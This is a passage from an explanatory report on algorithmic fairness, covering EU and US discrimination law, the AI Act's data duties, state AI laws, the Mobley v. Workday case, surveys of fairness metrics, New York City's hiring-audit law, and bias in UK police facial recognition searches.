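Kim's distinction is strongest when a company chooses between models that it trained without group data. It is weaker when the company trains a model under a fairness constraint, because Wilms and Heitz found that this can produce the same decisions as separate thresholds. The law would then permit one method and forbid the other, even though the same people would get loans. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a model built either way.

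The Mortgage Bankers Association, like other critics, argues in its New Jersey suit that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. A partial answer is that a lender can sometimes reduce a disparity by switching to an equally accurate model that still judges every applicant by the same rule. If no such model exists, the lender can defend the disparity by proving that none does. Romero notes that no judge has yet ruled on the association's claims.

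European courts have instead focused on whether a preference is automatic. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that let an individual man's circumstances outweigh it. An automatic lower threshold for women looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*.

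### Indirect discrimination in EU law

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. There is no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The organisation has a defence if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. A less discriminatory alternative can weaken that defence, since a screening model is hard to call necessary if an equally good one would exclude fewer women.

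The *Seymour-Smith* case shows that judges do not apply a strict numerical test. British employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal, a condition met by 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women. The impact ratio is 0.89, but women were 38 per cent more likely than men to fail the condition. In 1999 the Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A majority of Britain's House of Lords then decided that the gap was large enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

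*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that European discrimination law gives programmers no settled rule to write into software. A judge has to decide whom to compare with whom, which region or workforce to count, how large a disadvantage must be, and whether the aim justifies it. European courts have answered these questions case by case and often by intuition. Wachter and colleagues add that people usually notice discrimination by comparing themselves with others, but a rejected applicant cannot see whom an algorithm accepted.

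They do not reject statistics. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted. Suppose women make up 60 per cent of an employer's rejected applicants and 40 per cent of those it accepts, a disparity of 20 percentage points. Separating the applicants by type of job gives a different result:

| | Rejected | Women among them | Accepted | Women among them |
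|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical jobs | 20 | 4 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Office jobs | 80 | 56 (70%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| All jobs | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Within each type of job the disparity is zero. As with conditional parity, a person still has to decide whether type of job is a legitimate basis for comparison, because software cannot. Developers may reasonably complain that they need a standard before a case reaches court. Under the proposal, they would know what evidence to collect and publish, but a court might still disagree with them.

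Some uses of a proxy may count as direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows an organisation to justify. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly in the same way if it relies on a trait inseparable from a protected characteristic. A model that marks people down for having taken maternity leave would be an example, whereas one that marks them down for any career break would more likely fall under the indirect test.

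### The AI Act's duty on data

Discrimination law judges a decision after its effects appear, whereas Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the data beforehand. It applies to developers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and reflect the places and settings where it will be used. A hospital model trained on patients from one country may therefore need more data before its developer sells it in another.

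Developers must also examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as in the predictive policing loop. To check for bias, developers may process sensitive data under the conditions set out earlier.

Article 10 gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", which could mean matching the population's proportions or covering small groups well. The phrase "for the intended purpose" leaves developers to justify their choice. Compliance also does not guarantee fair decisions, because representative data can still have a biased label, such as medical cost.

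The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The rules on indirect discrimination already apply to both.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the three-step employment test remains law and applicants can still use it in court. But they lost the help of federal investigators in September 2025, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its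 rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The CFPB made the largest change for lenders. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the agency had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and replaced language in force since 1977, under which regulators read the credit law as including an "effects test".

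The legal dispute is over how to read a statute that does not mention effects. The CFPB argues that Congress provided for disparate impact in other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, but not in this one, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) explains. Opponents cite the law's legislative history and the long practice of regulators and courts. Under the new rule, lenders will face claims only where documents such as emails show intentional bias. This standard is hard to apply to a model because a score can overestimate women's risk without using gender, as in the lending audit, and there may be no document showing intent.

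The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to increase lending to disadvantaged groups. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement by Rouzer (2026) for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second challenge.

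Lenders still have reasons to look for less discriminatory models. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact. Courts can also interpret the credit law for themselves, and borrowers have five years to sue under it. State enforcement also continues. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest after the executive order, and in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general promised in guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

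### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Businesses called it too burdensome, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and no longer requires risk-management programmes or impact assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

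The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies, from 1 January 2027, to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about their job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Someone who gets a bad result must receive an explanation within 30 days. They can also correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by a trained person with authority to change it. The reviewer must not simply default to the system's output, and the hiring experiments suggest this requirement is hard to meet.

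These rights help individuals more than groups. A woman who is refused a loan can correct her income on file, but she cannot demand a correction to her score, and the explanation she gets does not include how often the lender refuses women. The new law does not create a private right to sue, but it divides responsibility between developers and their customers when someone sues under existing discrimination law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

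Enforcement may start slowly. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation, and he has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that this promise is not binding. A court order in the xAI case also barred enforcement of the old law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on the company's planned request for an injunction. Federal opposition has also continued. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

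California has two relevant sets of rules. Employment regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias. The second set, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*, falls under the state's privacy law and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. If a lender's staff understand each score, weigh it with other evidence and can overrule it, Colorado's law covers the system but California's privacy rules do not.

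Covered businesses in California must let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. An employer is exempt if it uses the system only to assess people's ability to do the job and the system works without unlawful discrimination. This gives employers a reason to test for disparities, since they would have trouble claiming the exemption without evidence.

### Mobley v. Workday

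In the leading American case on automated hiring, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software supplier Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Other applicants have joined him, alleging discrimination against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

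Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. The plaintiffs argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because the employers delegated applicant screening to its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate-impact claims. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who were 40 or older.

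Workday then argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country instead. On 22 June 2026 she rejected the argument because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. In the same ruling, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

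These rulings leave open whether the software discriminates. At this stage the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would give the plaintiffs a remedy. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday acted as an agent and that its tools caused a disparity. Workday could then defend the tools as job-related. The judge could also revoke the age claim's nationwide status if the applicants' experiences turn out to differ too much.

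Workday says the claims are false because its tools consider only qualifications, not protected traits, and do not make hiring decisions. The first point is a better defense against a claim of direct discrimination than one of disparate impact, because a qualification can exclude one group more often than another. The second is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between customers, since one employer might read every application while another looks only at the candidates the software ranks highest.

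## Which metrics are used in which sectors

Few laws specify which fairness metric an organisation must use. American employment law starts by comparing selection rates, but hospitals, lenders and researchers can usually choose from many metrics, and their choice can determine whether a system appears fair.

### What researchers measure

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler surveyed peer-reviewed articles that tested the fairness of a predictive algorithm on real-world data. They searched three databases for work published between January 2015 and March 2025, screened 3,563 articles and kept 329. They then dropped 17 that reported no fairness analysis, leaving 312.

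These articles used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, with a median of three per article. Sixty of the metrics are calculated from the confusion matrix, and they account for about 80 per cent of all uses. Only 19 metrics appeared ten times or more. Nine in ten articles dealt with yes-or-no predictions. Only eight articles compared an algorithm with human decisions, so this research offers little evidence on whether algorithms are fairer than people.

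Three-quarters of the articles (75.3 per cent) justified their metrics only by citing earlier work that had used them. Another 10.3 per cent gave a plausible argument without evidence. Only 15 articles (4.8 per cent) gave evidence that the metric suited the setting, while 28 proposed a new metric. Two articles consulted people who use the algorithm in their work, and none consulted people subject to its decisions.

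These figures may make researchers look more careless than they are. Nearly half of the articles presented a new method, and comparing a new method with older ones is a good reason to use the same metrics. That reason is not enough if the article also claims that the method would make loan or bail decisions fairer.

The survey covers health care, criminal justice, education, human resources and social work, among other fields, but does not break down the metrics by field. It also covers research articles, and a metric that is common in journals may be rare in deployed systems. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 software-engineering studies and found little collaboration with industry and few methods close to industrial use.

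### Clinical prediction

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies published from 2014 to 2024. Only 19 of the metrics were made for health care, and only one measures clinical utility, which is whether acting on the predictions does patients more good than harm.

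An earlier version, by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, has slightly lower counts but sets out the reasoning. It gives the usual formula for clinical utility:

net benefit = TPR × base rate − FPR × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the chosen threshold. If a hospital scans everyone with at least a 10 per cent risk of cancer, w is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which means the hospital would accept nine unneeded scans to find one cancer. Suppose its model catches 70 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of healthy people in both of two groups:

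| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 100 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 70 | 28 |
| Unneeded scans | 270 | 288 |
| Net benefit, in cancers found | 70 − 270/9 = 40 | 28 − 288/9 = −4 |

The model satisfies equalised odds, but by the hospital's standard group B would be better off with no scans. Only 9 per cent of the people flagged in B have cancer, below the 10 per cent risk at which the hospital considers a scan worthwhile. Equal error rates cannot show this because they do not measure whether a group benefits from the model.

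Matos and colleagues also recommend comparing AUC across groups, because it does not depend on a threshold, which may be arbitrary. They accept comparisons of true and false positive rates if a study reports both, but advise against combining the two into a single equalised-odds figure, which is hard to interpret. They reject comparisons of overall accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

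Matos and colleagues suggest pairing AUC with a calibration plot for each group, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients within a group. A model could overestimate every woman's risk by half and still have the same AUC for women and men. They also note that most fairness metrics come without confidence intervals, although some groups are often small.

Many clinical models are published without any fairness metric. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none evaluated one. This result depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. The review found it "somewhat common" for papers to compare measures such as AUC by sex or race, which Matos and colleagues would count, but the papers did not discuss what the differences meant for fairness. The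 review covers only two diseases, and its search dates from November 2023, so newer papers may report fairness metrics more often.

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that studies of fairness in clinical AI concentrate on a few patient characteristics and on equal model performance between groups. These studies rarely involve clinicians.

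### Six sectors compared

The table draws on prominent audits, official tests and legal standards rather than a count of which metrics organisations use. The second column therefore lists influential metrics, which may not be the most common ones.

| Sector | Influential metric | Where it came from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Impact ratio | US federal guidelines of 1978 | Whether the tool picks people who can do the job |
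| Credit | Impact ratio for approvals, and gaps in price | Borrowed from employment law | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Health | Gaps in AUC or error rates | Medical statistics and machine learning | Whether patients benefit, and whether the label measures illness |
| Criminal justice | Predictive parity or calibration; false positive rates | Research on biased tests; ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS | Crimes without an arrest, and the harm done by detention |
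| Welfare | No settled choice: demographic parity in Dutch guidance, false positive share in Amsterdam | A human rights body; city officials | Whether flags are justified; the risk to people who did nothing wrong |
| Face recognition | Ratio of false positive rates | Tests of biometric security | Photo quality on site, and what staff do after a match |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the available data. In a face recognition test, the tester knows whether two photographs show the same person, so both kinds of error are easy to count. An employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, but it knows whom it rejected, so it can calculate selection rates. A welfare office can calculate the false positive share from its own case files, but not the false positive rate.

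A metric that is easy to calculate may still measure the harm poorly. A benefit claimant who is wrongly flagged, for example, has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of a government-chosen fairness metric. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

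For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under discrimination law.

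An impact ratio based on the median score can miss disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 30/70, or 0.43.

The audits don't cover age or disability, and they don't check whether the scores predict job performance. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only one type of bias, and only for race and gender.

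#### How many employers published an audit

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for published ones for *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had found 116, posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Companies with no public audit have not necessarily broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. The term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty.

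Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier search had found 13 reports in which 96 per cent of the ratios were above 0.8. These results are compatible because the 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the remaining 4 per cent is roughly one low ratio per report.

#### What the published ratios can hide

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could change a group's selection rate. If x applicants are unknown, the rate lies between

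selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not give their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be from 30 to 63 per cent, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. In the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same make-up as known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

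The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Pooling can cancel out opposite gaps:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance jobs | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

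*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers also assessed each position separately, as federal guidelines do. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6 per cent) had an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 and a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana said that earlier research had averaged across all the positions a vendor screened.

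This is strong evidence that pooling hides gaps, because it comes from real decisions and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The exact percentage is less certain, since about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race.

An audit of a single tool can also miss gaps that build up over several stages. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which fails it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) therefore follows candidates through the successive stages of recruitment at a public employment agency.

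#### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. That department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

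All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the exercise could not detect employers that had ignored the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

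The department may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Reporting only the favourable results

An organisation that chooses its metric after seeing the results can nearly always find a favourable one. The benefits office in the earlier example could truthfully report that its model has equal error rates for both groups, without mentioning that its flags are much less reliable for group B.

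Putman and colleagues call this "fairness washing", and Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models that produce better figures. Five metrics, each reported as a difference or a ratio, at one of three thresholds and on one of two years of data, give 60 results to choose from. This can mislead even when a developer sincerely believes that the favourable metric is the right one. The surveys cannot measure how often it happens because they count only the metrics that researchers reported.

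Local Law 144 required everyone to use the same metric, but this shifted discretion to other decisions. Employers can still decide whether the law covers their tool, and auditors can choose which data to pool. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would give every group about the same result whatever the tool did.

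Another solution would be for developers to publish their metric, threshold, groups and largest acceptable gap before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial begins. This works only if someone can verify the publication date and later compares the plan with the results.

The developer could also publish the four counts in the confusion matrix for every group. Readers could then calculate any of the group metrics, as outsiders did with ProPublica's figures on COMPAS. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require audits to be machine-readable and stored in a central public collection with the version of the tool. They also want employers to keep old audits available, because some had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address.

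Publishing the counts is the best of these solutions because readers do not have to trust the developer's choice of metric. However, counts for very small groups could identify individuals, and readers cannot tell from the counts alone whether the labels are biased or the auditor left out half of the applicants.

### Whether variation is a fault

There is a good case for standard definitions of fairness metrics. Matos and colleagues found 12 conflicting ways of classifying the metrics, and many metrics that differ only slightly. Putman and colleagues had to merge metrics that appeared under different names in different articles. Nepomuceno and Petrillo argue that a single definition of fairness would make evaluations much easier to compare. A common formula for each named metric would provide some of that benefit without requiring everyone to use the same metric.

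The case for using one metric across all sectors is weak because errors cause different harms in each. In cancer screening, the worst error is usually a missed cancer, so the true positive rate matters most. In a fraud investigation, a false positive harms an innocent person. Face recognition can need different metrics for different uses. At a passport gate, a missed match makes a traveller queue for a human check, while in a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

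Matos and colleagues favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, like the minimum cancer detection rate discussed earlier, instead of standardising the gap between groups. They point out that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 for two groups are as far apart as AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, but the clinical consequences may be very different.

Organisations can therefore reasonably use different metrics, provided each can justify its choice by explaining whom each error harms, how reliable its records are and why it considers the remaining gap acceptable. By that standard, the small share of articles with evidence for their metric, 4.8 per cent, is more troubling than the number of metrics, 144. Putman and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of a universal definition makes the reasons for choosing one more important and does not make every definition equally valid.

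The stated reason for choosing a metric can still be a poor one. Amsterdam's officials explained why they chose the false positive share, but that metric did not show the higher risk to innocent non-Dutch applicants. Publishing the reasons at least lets others challenge them, including people subject to the system. They may object to the screening itself, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did.

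## Who bears the errors

Fairness metrics count errors, but the same error can cost one person an afternoon and another their home. One way to account for this is to multiply a group's errors by what each costs its members. For wrongful flags,

burden per member = number of checks × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × average cost of a wrongful flag

Equalised odds covers only one term in this formula, the false positive rate. The false positive share also depends on the base rate. Neither includes how often an organisation checks people or what happens to them afterwards.

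In the benefits example, the false positive rate is 20 per cent in both groups. Suppose the office stops payments during an investigation. A claimant with savings loses about £50 in time and phone calls. A claimant without savings loses about £400, mostly in overdraft charges and penalties for late rent. If 20 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B have no savings, the burdens are:

| | Group A | Group B |
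|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 160 |
| Average cost of a wrongful flag | £120 | £260 |
| Total burden | £14,400 | £41,600 |
| Total burden if payments continue | £6,000 | £8,000 |

Group B's burden is 2.9 times group A's, although the error rates are equal. If the office also checked B twice as often, B's burden would be 5.8 times A's.

The last row assumes that the office keeps paying people while it investigates, so a wrongful flag costs a person in either group £50. This removes most of the gap without changing the model and leaves both groups better off, whereas levelling down helps nobody.

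The sum omits the larger debt that an overpaid claimant may face later if the model misses them. An eviction is also not equivalent to several hundred wasted phone calls, and the total doesn't show whether 160 people each suffered one error or 16 people each suffered ten.

### British police searches of custody photographs

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. A "positive" here is a photograph that the software returns as a possible match. A positive burdens the person in the photograph, who may become a suspect.

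The test itself is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. To count false positives, it searched for volunteers whose own photographs it had left out of the database, so any match was wrong. The software gives each match a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold:

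| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Wrong match, white | Wrong match, Asian | Wrong match, Black | Wrong match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people came almost entirely from women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3 per cent) than for women (3.0 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent, but even 5 per cent is far above the rate for white people.

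These rates describe the person the police are looking for, who is not in the database and so is not directly harmed by a wrong match. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the harm falls on people whose photographs are in the database, and that a wrong match usually belongs to the same group as the person sought. It estimated who would appear as the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to recent arrests. The arrest numbers it used give the first column below:

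| | Share of people searched for | Share of top wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the wrong matches is about nine times their share of the searches. The real figures will differ because the police database does not hold equal numbers from each group. The laboratory also found that the mix of people searched for can affect who is wrongly matched more than the software's bias does, so policing decisions matter as well as the algorithm. According to freedom-of-information figures, 24 per cent of the people South Wales officers photographed for face-recognition identity checks in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of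 innocent people on police databases* that the custody database also includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime.

#### The higher threshold and its reversal

According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), the Home Office had the first results in March 2024 and its ministers learned of the bias that October. Police chiefs had learned of it in September. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

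The drop from 56 to 14 per cent does not measure how many offenders the police failed to identify, because a wrong match counts as a lead until someone checks it. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the wrong matches and about 7 per cent of the correct ones. The loss of correct matches was probably larger in practice, because the volunteers' photographs were much clearer than typical security footage. The higher threshold also created a gap in correct matches between racial groups. At 0.90 the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people. A missed match can also harm others, because an offender may remain free. To weigh this harm properly against that of wrong matches, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads to see how many were correct.

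The police lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement quoted by DESIblitz, which said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was made to protect the public. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve this. If the police use 0.75, the rate for Black women is nearer to 39 per cent than to the widely reported 9.9 per cent.

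#### Does checking by officers protect people?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions and that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

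His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, tested this defence in a report published on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, searches existing images). Some checked too little before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that officers had searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

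CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that police did not always record their searches. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore less reassuring, because a force cannot trace an arrest to a search it never logged. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator's audits found forces complied less well with the rules on searching existing images than with those on live cameras.

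According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98 per cent of searches produced no match or lead. The two figures come from different forces and periods, but together they suggest that most of what the software returns is wrong or useless. Officers must be catching most of these errors, or there would be far more wrongful investigations. But if they dismiss 95 per cent of wrong matches for every group, the ratio of wrong matches between groups stays the same.

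#### The replacement and the new law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and photographs as the current system. It made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds, a large improvement on the current system. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a looser setting, the false positive rate was 8.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8 per cent for those over 41. At a much stricter setting, the algorithm found 95 per cent of Black men and 90 per cent of Black women.

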